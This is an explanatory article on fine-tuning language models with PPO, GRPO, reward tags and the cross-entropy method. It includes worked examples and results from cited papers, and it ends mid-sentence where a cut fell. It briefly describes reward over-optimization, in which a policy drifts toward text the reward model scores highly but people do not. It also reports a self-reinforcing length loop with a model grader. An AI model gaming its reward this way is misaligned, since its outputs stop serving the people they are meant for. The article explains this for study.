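# Reward tags and the cross-entropy method for fine-tuning language models

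## What problem do reward tags and sample selection try to solve?

Reward tags and the cross-entropy method are two ways to fine-tune a language model so that its answers score higher on some measure of quality. Both belong to the stage after pretraining, when developers turn a model that continues web text into one that answers questions well. A common tool at this stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the actions with higher rewards. For large language models, this means running several big networks together and tuning how they interact. Reward tags and the cross-entropy method have the same goal but use supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples.

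### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text; software draws one, appends it and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

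Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. In the *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Nathan Lambert points out that this setting is much simpler than a game or a robot's task. The response does not determine the next prompt, so one prompt and one response make a complete episode, and the reward is normally given for the whole response.

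Before any reward comes in, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to minimize

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on tokens the model considered unlikely. The sum includes only the response tokens, because developers mask the prompt to keep the model from learning to predict users' questions.

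Under this loss, a mediocre response affects the weights in the same way as an excellent one, and no term marks a response as something to avoid. To train on quality, developers need to express it as a number.

### From human comparisons to a reward

That number usually comes from a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers then took a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, removed the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output one number instead.

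The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88 percent chance of winning the comparison, and equal scores to an even chance. Only differences count: adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions as they were. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A statement such as "this response has reward 5" means something only for a particular reward model with a particular normalization, which matters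 for any method that writes rewards out as numbers.

A reward model is also only an approximation of what people want. A policy under strong pressure to raise the score can drift into text that the reward model rates highly and people do not, a failure known as over-optimization. The standard remedy is to keep the policy near a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reward-based training. The objective becomes

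$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

with an average over prompts as well. The average of the logarithm, taken over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. It measures how far the one distribution has moved from the other, in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference model loses 0.035 points of reward, and one that has become ten times as probable loses 0.115.

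### One step of PPO

The objective is short to write down but awkward to optimize, because the average runs over responses that the policy itself draws, and drawing a token is a discrete choice that calculus cannot pass through. Policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big(R(x,y)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big( R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big)$$

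The right-hand side can be estimated from samples and their rewards alone. It is also close to supervised fine-tuning, because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the supervised loss would move the weights, and the reward scales that update. The estimate is noisy, but subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The baseline is the expected reward for that prompt, and the reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

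InstructGPT used a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows.

The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the system stores each token's probability as the policy generates it. The reward model scores each finished response, and the system assigns this score to the last token. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the system subtracts $\beta$ times the log ratio at every position, including the last, as a small KL adjustment.

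Next the system estimates advantages, and for this PPO has a further network, the critic (or value model). At each position $t$ the critic predicts $V_t$, the total reward still to come. If $r_t$ is the reward at that token, then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

measures how much better things went than the critic had predicted one token earlier. If the critic predicted 1.2 before a token and 1.7 after it, and the token itself carried no reward, $\delta_t$ is 0.5. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. Generalized advantage estimation adds up the present and later differences with shrinking weights, $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, and the setting $\lambda$ determines how far ahead the sum effectively reaches.

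The last part is the update. Generating text is expensive, so developers want several gradient steps from each batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the gap with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's present probability to its stored one, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

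Schulman and colleagues suggest a clipping range of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability to 0.12 but gives no further reward beyond that. If its advantage is negative, the objective rewards lowering the probability to 0.08 and no further. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, clipping has no effect and the full gradient pushes it back. The probability can still pass these limits because updates for other tokens change the same weights. Clipping is meant to prevent the destructively large changes that repeated steps on one batch can otherwise cause. Meanwhile, the critic trains on the squared error of its predictions. The new policy then generates new responses, and the process repeats.

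Four models take part:

| Model | Job in a PPO round | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No |

PPO has more settings to choose than supervised training, where the main ones are the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023), the NVIDIA paper that proposed conditional alignment, lists the values for its PPO baseline. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic, the KL coefficient was 0.01, and $\lambda$ was 0.95. Each round used 1,024 responses in mini-batches of 128, so the policy took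 eight gradient steps before generating new responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a KL coefficient of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to over-optimize against. Developers must also choose the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the critic's starting weights, which usually come from the reward model.

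### GRPO: the same loop without the critic

The critic is an obvious candidate for removal. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a bottleneck, because PPO must keep in memory a network that is often as large as the policy. The critic is also hard to train well when only the last token receives a score, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes. That paper introduces group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it applies to every token in the response. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. If all the responses in a group earn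 the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the KL term produces a gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. GRPO has become popular for training on reasoning tasks, where many developers now switch off the KL penalty, according to the *RLHF Book*.

### Why look for a substitute?

Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023, before GRPO, and much of their criticism of PPO concerned engineering. The four models in a large PPO run do not fit on one machine. In the NVIDIA system they describe, the models run on separate machines and exchange data over a network. The policy generates responses and sends them to the other three models, which return scores, probabilities and values. Only then can the policy and critic train. One configuration with a 22-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter critic uses 22 machines with eight graphics processors each. The policy and critic must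 handle both inference and training, which need different optimizations, and machines sit idle while they wait for one another. Hu and colleagues also cite PPO's reputation for instability.

A supervised loss avoids most of this. It needs no critic because there is no advantage to estimate. It needs no clip either, because the target text stays the same as the weights change, and the loss doesn't correct for which policy wrote it. Offline training also avoids generating responses during training, because developers use a fixed set that people or earlier models may have written. The reward model scores this set once, before training starts, and can then be unloaded from memory. In online training, the current model keeps generating new responses, as it does in PPO and GRPO.

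During offline training, the model's weights change and it begins to write responses unlike those in the fixed set. These new responses are never scored, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation of their framework. The plain supervised loss also lacks a KL term, so how far the model moves from its starting point depends on the data and the length of training. GRPO removes the need for a critic, but it still generates responses throughout training, and more of them per prompt.

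### One prompt and two scored answers

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and two answers. Answer A, "Air scatters blue light more than red light", has a reward of 3. Answer B, "It reflects the sea", has a reward of 1.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on both answers would make both more probable, regardless of their scores. PPO's update depends on the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts a reward of 2 for this prompt, then, leaving aside the KL adjustments, A scores about one point above the prediction and B about one point below, so the update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, within the limits of the clip. If the critic wrongly predicts 4, both answers score below the prediction, and the update lowers the probability of both. GRPO doesn't use a prediction. It subtracts the mean of the two rewards, which is 2, from each reward and divides by their standard deviation,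 which is 1, giving advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B.

In conditional alignment, developers put a reward tag, a short piece of text with the answer's score, in front of each answer. They train the model on both high-scoring and low-scoring answers with the supervised loss, then supply a high tag when they use the model. In the cross-entropy method, they keep only the high-scoring answers, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat the process with fresh samples from the new model.

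## How is a model trained to write at a requested reward level?

Conditional alignment is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a reward tag added to the model's input, so most of the work is preparing the data.

### From a raw score to a training string

Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 instructions with responses, then trained a reward model on human comparisons from two public datasets. For the alignment stage, they took about 100,000 responses from the data used in these two stages. The set included poor answers as well as good ones, because comparison data contain a rejected response for every preferred one. The reward model scored each response once.

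Raw scores have no fixed zero or range, so the researchers normalized them:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the raw scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. A normalized score of 1 means that a response scored one standard deviation above the mean. The researchers wrote the normalized score into the text to one decimal place, after a label identifying it as a reward score. They placed it between the instruction and the response because a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

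Take the two answers about the blue sky, with raw rewards of 3 and 1, and suppose that the whole dataset has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 (both figures are invented for the example). Answer A then gets (3 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 1.5, and answer B gets −1.0. The model sees these strings, read from left to right:

| | Instruction | Tag | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, answer A | Why is the sky blue? | score 1.5 | Air scatters blue light more than red light |
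| Training, answer B | Why is the sky blue? | score −1.0 | It reflects the sea |
| Use | Why is the sky blue? | score 5.0 | (the model writes this part) |

The loss is the supervised loss with one more item to the right of the bar:

$$L_{\text{CA}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \tilde r, y_{<t})$$

The sum covers only the response tokens, so the model never has to predict the score. The loss counts A and B equally, whatever their rewards. The tag affects the model only because it helps to predict which response follows. Suppose that half the answers to this question in the dataset are A and half are B. Without the tag, a model can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per answer. It can bring the loss close to zero by using the tag, so gradient descent trains it to do so. When the score is only weakly related to the response, the model learns little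 from the tag, and training is close to plain fine-tuning on good and bad answers together.

Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate as for supervised fine-tuning, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and batches of 128, so one pass over the data takes about 780 updates. At inference, they used the same template with a score of 5.0. Most scores in their dataset lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so the model had to extrapolate.

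### One question at three reward levels

Hu and colleagues show how one trained model replied to "How can I improve my time management skills?" under three tags. With a tag of 5, the model wrote a list of tips that starts with setting clear goals and making a schedule. With a tag of 0, its reply was a question about what kinds of things the user needed to do. With a tag of −5, it wrote a garbled instruction to write Python code for a differential equation.

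The reply at −5 has nothing to do with time management. A reward model for helpfulness presumably gives its lowest scores to broken or off-topic text, and the language model seems to have learned to write such text on request. The example shows that the tag can change the reply completely, but showing that a tag of 2 gives better answers than a tag of 1 would take measurements over many prompts.

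### From control codes to returns

Developers used tags to steer text before they used them for rewards. CTRL, a language model from 2019, uses control codes, which are markers in the input that set properties such as style or content. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) included CTRL in a sentiment test. When the prompts had a negative tone, about 19 percent of CTRL's continuations were positive, compared with none of GPT-2's.

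Reinforcement learning researchers developed a similar idea, which *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the Decision Transformer (2021). Both train a policy $\pi(a \mid s, R)$ that chooses an action $a$ in situation $s$, given a target return $R$, the total reward to collect. This return-conditioned policy learns to predict the action that went with a given return in the data, whereas the usual methods estimate how much reward an action will bring or compute a gradient that raises the reward. When using the trained policy, the developer sets $R$ to a high value.

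The Decision Transformer has to account for rewards spread over many steps, but a language model's response earns a single reward, so one tag at the start is enough. Lu and colleagues' method, Quark, combines the two lines of work by using control codes that stand for reward levels. It also repeats the procedure on fresh samples, an exploration step that the Decision Transformer lacks.

### SteerLM: several attributes at once

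A single score doesn't show what was good or bad about an answer. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a chat model separate settings for seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, toxicity, violence, humor, creativity and inappropriateness. Their labels came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had rated each response. The researchers turned each rating into a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the attributes as text, for example "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

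SteerLM replaces the reward model with an attribute prediction model, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes out the attribute string. SteerLM uses it to label 348,600 conversations without attribute ratings, and to relabel those that people had already rated, since human raters differ in how strict they are. It then fine-tunes a second model to write the response from the prompt and the attribute string, and trains that model again on its own relabeled responses. For normal use, it sets quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0.

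Dong and colleagues tested the effect of the labels by fine-tuning a 43-billion-parameter model on all the Open Assistant conversations, once with labels and once without. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 questions against those of ChatGPT 3.5. The model trained without labels reached 79.7 percent of ChatGPT's total score, and the model trained with human labels reached 96.2 percent. Replacing the human labels with predicted ones later added 4.6 points. However, GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher scores, and the finished SteerLM model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's, so length may account for part of the gain.

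Dong and colleagues also tested whether intermediate settings have intermediate effects. They took 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke offensive replies, and scored SteerLM's responses with an automatic toxicity classifier:

| Toxicity setting | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The order is right, but the range is narrow, because the highest setting adds only 0.04 to the score. Humor changed more abruptly when the model was asked for a joke. It said it didn't know any when the humor setting was 6 or lower, and told one at 9. The change was more gradual on a question about how to spend a day, where the model gave a plain list of activities at low settings and added a playful remark at 6.

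Two follow-ups changed parts of the procedure. *HelpSteer* (2023) reduced the scale to five levels, from 0 to 4, and trained for 800 steps, nearly two passes over its data. *HelpSteer2* (2024) changed the loss, because training on labeled responses doesn't measure whether the model's own responses have the attributes a user requests. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from a trained SteerLM model and applies a KL loss that pulls the policy toward the distribution of responses implied by the attribute predictor. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses the original format for comparison, in a baseline trained on 361,018 conversations with SteerLM-style lists of attributes and levels.

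### OpenChat: the source of the data as a tag

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) labelled conversations by their source instead of scoring them with a reward model. It used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, about 6,000 from GPT-4 and the rest from the weaker GPT-3.5. In training, it put "GPT4" or "GPT3" before the speakers' names in each conversation. When the trained model was used, the prompt always had the "GPT4" label.

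OpenChat also weights the loss by source. Every GPT-4 conversation has a reward of 1 and every GPT-3.5 conversation a smaller reward $\alpha$, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left( e^{r_c/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \right)$$

where $c$ is the source and $r_c$ its reward. This is reward-weighted regression, supervised fine-tuning in which better examples count for more. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, values chosen for illustration, a GPT-4 conversation would count about 2.5 times as much as a GPT-3.5 one.

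Wang and colleagues derive the weighting from a reward objective with a KL penalty. Its ideal solution multiplies the distribution of responses from each source by $e^{r_c/\beta}$. This factor is constant because all conversations from one source have the same reward, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A model that could fit both sources perfectly would therefore reach the same solution without the weights. A real model uses one set of parameters for both sources. With the weights, training prioritizes fitting the GPT-4 examples, while the tag keeps the two styles separate.

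The resulting 13-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 77.3 percent on three chat benchmarks. Vicuna 1.5, which has the same base model and no tags, averaged 54.4 percent. Different teams trained the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags. Language models also judged the responses, and a model that imitates GPT-4 may have an advantage when GPT-4 is the judge.

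### What the model can reuse, and what it has to learn

The form of the tag determines how much the model can carry over from pretraining and from one reward level to another.

| Tag | Example | What the model can interpolate or reuse | What it must learn from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number as text | 1.5 | Values between those in the data, through its knowledge of digits | What the number measures, and that higher is better |
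| Quantile token | a new token for the top fifth | Nothing at first, since the tokens have no built-in order | The meaning of every token |
| Binary token | a new token for success | Nothing, since there is no middle level | The difference between the two tokens |
| Named attributes | quality:9,humor:0 | Levels within an attribute, the sense of its name, and new combinations | How the raters applied each scale |

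Writing the reward as a number in text lets developers request any value, but the training examples are spread unevenly over the scale. If the normalized scores of 100,000 responses followed a bell curve, about 4,000 responses would be tagged 0.0, about 175 would be tagged 2.5, and probably none would be tagged 5.0. A model that understands the order of numbers could still produce sensible text at values with few or no examples. Hu and colleagues assume that language models have this ability, but they tested only one format.

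Quark avoids the imbalance by ranking all the responses and cutting the ranking into equal groups, five in its toxicity and sentiment experiments. Each group gets a new token, and training draws equally from all the groups. With 100,000 responses, each token would have 20,000 examples. Only the ranking matters, so stretching or shifting the reward scale has no effect. But the best response in the dataset gets the same token as one that barely made the top fifth, so developers have no token for requesting only the best of that group.

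Binary tokens suit tasks where a response either succeeds or fails. Zhong and colleagues trained models to complete requests by calling software tools over several turns, with one token for successful attempts and another for failures. They then continued training with GRPO, in which the rewards provide no training signal when every response in a group scores the same. They assigned high and low tokens at random within each group to make a mix of successes and failures more likely.

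Named attributes offer the most control but require the most generalization. SteerLM's seven attributes with ten levels each allow 10 million combinations, while its training data held about 400,000 conversations. Most combinations therefore never occur in training, and the model has to generalize to them from what it learned about each attribute. Attributes can also be correlated in the data. For example, if funny answers usually got low quality ratings, the data would contain few answers rated high on both quality and humor.

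### Written feedback in place of a score

A tag can also be a sentence instead of a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that numeric scores discard too much information. A reviewer might call one answer correct but redundant and another compact but full of typos, yet give both a score of 0.8. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, since a high score is easier to get on a simple math problem than on a difficult programming task.

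Their feedback-conditional policy takes a written comment where conditional alignment takes a score. The comment stands before the instruction, between two special markers, and the loss is again the ordinary one on the response. With enough data and capacity, training leads to

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y')}$$

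where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the training responses and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the chance that response $y$ receives comment $c$. Suppose the reference model writes answer A about the sky 20 percent of the time and answer B 80 percent. A reviewer calls A "accurate and clear" in 60 percent of cases and B in 10 percent. The products are 0.12 and 0.08, so a model asked for an "accurate and clear" answer should write A 60 percent of the time. Answer B keeps the other 40 percent because the reviewer sometimes praises it too. The formula also covers numerical tags, with the score in place of the comment.

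Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, write eight solutions to each math problem. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments. After training, they tested the same model with different comments on problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems. It solved 68.5 percent with a fully positive comment and 17.1 percent with a fully negative one, while the base model without this training solved 63.8 percent. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7 to 74.3 percent, and accuracy fell to 53.9 percent. The model therefore responded to the content of a comment as well as its tone.

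Over five math benchmarks, the feedback-conditional policy trained on comments alone averaged 28.8 percent, compared with 27.0 for the base model and 30.4 for a model fine-tuned only on correct solutions. Repeated rounds of training with new solutions and comments raised the average to 38.7 percent, about level with GRPO at 38.4. Luo and colleagues describe these as pilot experiments, and the main comparison uses a single base model. They had to exclude comments about length from the repeated rounds because requests for concise solutions produced shorter solutions, GPT-5-nano praised them as concise, and the next round of training shortened them further.

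Earlier work also trained on written comments. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) used GPT-3.5's comments for dialogue and found that the model stayed close to its supervised starting point. The paper's version of SteerLM drifted much further, but it used different labels and training data from the original. Other methods show the model a criticism of a first draft and train it to write the corrected version. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to follow comments may also follow wrong ones.

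## What is the cross-entropy method, and how is it applied to a language model?

The cross-entropy method is a general-purpose optimizer that began as a tool for estimating very small probabilities.

### From rare events to optimization

Rubinstein (1997), in *Optimization of computer simulation models with rare events*, worked on simulations in which the important event almost never happens, so nearly all ordinary runs are wasted. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution under which the event is common, then multiplies each result by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The new distribution is hard to choose. Rubinstein first looked for the one that minimizes the variance of the estimate. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (1999), he instead used a cross-entropy criterion, which often gives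 a simple formula, and applied the procedure to optimization.

*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) compares the method with ordinary simulation on a network of five links with random lengths. The chance that the shortest route through the network exceeds a certain length is about 1 in 75,000. Ordinary simulation took 100 million runs and 6,350 seconds to estimate this chance with an error of 3 percent. The cross-entropy method used five rounds of 1,000 runs to find a better distribution to sample from, then drew 100,000 runs from it, and reached the same accuracy in 3 seconds.

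For optimization, the rare event is a score close to the best possible. A distribution that makes this event common is one that generates near-optimal solutions. The algorithm starts from any reasonable distribution $f(x; v_0)$ with parameters $v_0$ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw $N$ candidates from the current distribution $f(x; v_{t-1})$.
2. Compute the score $S(x_i)$ of each candidate.
3. Set the threshold $\gamma_t$ so that the best fraction $\rho$ of the candidates reaches it. These candidates form the elite set, and $\rho$ is the elite fraction, typically between 0.01 and 0.1.
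4. Refit the distribution to the elite set by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the elite candidates as probable as possible:

$$v_t = \arg\max_v \sum_{i:\, S(x_i) \ge \gamma_t} \ln f(x_i; v)$$

The algorithm stops when the threshold has not changed for several rounds. It needs no correction ratio because the starting distribution is arbitrary and there is no original probability to estimate.

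The fourth step follows from a KL divergence. The ideal distribution for the next round would be the current one restricted to candidates that reach the threshold. Call it $g^*$. The available family of distributions may not contain $g^*$, so the method picks the member closest to it:

$$\text{KL}(g^* \,\|\, f_v) = \mathbb{E}_{g^*}\big(\ln g^*(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{g^*}\big(\ln f(x; v)\big)$$

Only the second term depends on $v$. The elite candidates are samples from $g^*$, so their average log probability estimates the expectation in that term. The refit in step 4 maximizes this average.

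### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a question has five possible answers, with the rewards and starting probabilities below, and the elite fraction is 0.2. The calculation uses exact probabilities to avoid sampling noise.

| Answer | Reward | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| C | 3 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
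| E | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.33 |

The threshold is the highest reward that at least 20 percent of the distribution reaches. At the start, 15 percent reaches a reward of 4 and 40 percent reaches a reward of 3, so the threshold is 3. Refitting removes D and E and divides the other probabilities by 0.40. In round 2, 12.5 percent reaches 5 and 37.5 percent reaches 4, so the threshold rises to 4 and C drops out. A third round would leave only A.

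B stays twice as probable as A as long as both pass the threshold, even though A has the higher reward. The reward only determines which answers are in the elite set, and how far an answer scores above the threshold doesn't affect the refit.

Real samples bring a further problem. With 20 samples in the first round, there is a 36 percent chance that A never appears. The refit would then give A a probability of zero, and no later round could bring it back. De Boer and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing, which mixes the new parameters with the old ones:

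$$v_t = \alpha\, w_t + (1-\alpha)\, v_{t-1}$$

Here $w_t$ is the result of the refit. In their experience, values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best. With $\alpha = 0.7$, an unlucky A would keep a probability of 0.015.

In this example, every answer has its own probability. Most applications use a distribution with far fewer parameters than possible solutions. In another example, De Boer and colleagues search for a hidden string of ten binary digits, where the score is the number of correct digits. The distribution has one probability per digit, and each round draws 50 strings and keeps the best tenth. In one run, the second digit's chance of being correct first fell from 0.5 to 0.4, but by the third round all the probability was on the right string. Fitting each digit's probability separately lets the method combine correct digits from different strings, so it can generate a string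 better than any drawn so far.

### The method, the loss and the data filter

"Cross-entropy" is also the name of a quantity, defined for two distributions $f$ and $g$ as $H(f,g) = -\mathbb{E}_f(\log g(x))$ (Moss, 2020, *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*). The supervised loss used to train language models is this quantity, with the training data as $f$ and the model as $g$. The cross-entropy method minimizes the same quantity when it refits, but it also repeatedly draws samples, scores them and selects an elite set, which are not part of the loss itself.

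Machine translation researchers use "cross-entropy method" in a third sense, for a way of choosing training sentences. They score each sentence by its cross-entropy under a general language model minus its cross-entropy under a language model for the target subject, such as medicine, and keep the sentences with the highest scores. This selects from an existing collection the text that most resembles writing on the target subject, without using a reward or generating new candidates.

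### The steps on a language model

A language model is already a distribution over responses, so each step has a direct counterpart.

| Step | Classical method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Any broad distribution | A pretrained or fine-tuned model |
| Sample | Draw candidate solutions | Generate responses to a set of prompts |
| Score | Compute $S(x)$ | Run a reward model or check the final answer |
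| Select | Keep the top fraction | Keep the best responses |
| Refit | Maximum likelihood, often with an exact formula | Supervised fine-tuning by gradient descent |

The last row follows from writing out the refit. If $E$ is the elite set of prompts with their responses, maximum likelihood asks for the weights

$$\arg\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \Big( -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big)$$

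because the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The right-hand side is the supervised fine-tuning loss, summed over the elite responses. A developer who can already fine-tune a model on human-written answers can therefore use the same training code, and only has to add sampling and scoring.

However, fine-tuning only approximates the refit. De Boer and colleagues advise drawing more samples than the distribution has parameters, often five to ten times as many for one class of problems. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would mean tens of billions of responses, but Hu and colleagues' alignment dataset has about 100,000. A model that fully minimized the loss on so few examples would memorize them. Developers stop training much earlier, so the model keeps most of what it had already learned. Stopping early has an effect similar to smoothing,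 although no single setting corresponds to $\alpha$. In *Follow the Winners*, De Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) also replace the exact refit with gradient steps, and they choose elite samples from small batches of stored attempts.

### The equivalence theorem

*Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) states the link between fine-tuning and the refit as a theorem. It studies a search for good neural-network designs in which a language model writes each design as a Python program. The quality $q$ of a design is its validation accuracy after one pass of training. In each cycle, the model writes $N$ designs. The system keeps those that reach a fixed quality threshold $\tau$ and differ enough from earlier ones, adds them to a growing collection, and fine-tunes the model on this collection together with a fixed set of human-made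 designs.

The theorem says that the fine-tuned weights are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \text{KL}(\hat p_t \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over designs and $\hat p_t$ gives equal probability to every design in the training set. The proof is short. With $M$ different designs in the set, the KL divergence equals the average loss per design minus $\ln M$, and $\ln M$ doesn't depend on the weights. If a set has two designs, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the average loss is 1.61 and the divergence is 0.92. The difference is 0.69, or $\ln 2$, and it would be the same for any other model.

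This result holds for fine-tuning on any dataset and needs no assumptions about quality or convergence. Adhikari and colleagues call it an instance of "a standard algebraic identity". For the whole cycle to be the cross-entropy method, $\hat p_t$ would also have to represent the elite samples of the current round. In their system, it includes designs from earlier cycles and human-made designs that never had to reach the threshold. The threshold is also fixed, and they acknowledge that an adaptive one would support stronger guarantees.

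Assumptions enter with the paper's second theorem, which says that the average quality never falls from one cycle to the next, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. It requires four things:

- Quality lies between 0 and 1.
- The starting model has some chance of writing an elite design.
- As the number of samples grows, the training data approach the current model's own distribution restricted to elite designs.
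- The refit preserves quality. If the target distribution is on average at least as good as the current model, the closest distribution that the model can represent must be at least as good as the current model too.

The last assumption matters most. Selection alone guarantees that the elite designs are at least as good on average as the model's typical output, but a model that fits them badly could lose the gain. The assumption holds exactly if the model can represent every possible distribution. Adhikari and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they say the assumption cannot currently be verified in that case. The third assumption also fits their system poorly, because the older designs and the filter against similar ones pull the training data away from the current model's distribution.

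The paper compares the theory with an earlier experiment that ran three language models for 22 cycles. The smoothed average quality rose from about 0.62 to 0.68, as the theorem predicts. The share of designs above the threshold leveled off at 73 to 76 percent, although it would approach 100 percent for a model that could represent the whole elite set. The paper suggests that LoRA causes this limit, but the theory doesn't predict its value.

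### Four procedures that resemble the method

Filtering alignment is the simplest relative of the cross-entropy method. Hu and colleagues tested it alongside conditional alignment, on the same fixed set of scored responses. Its loss is

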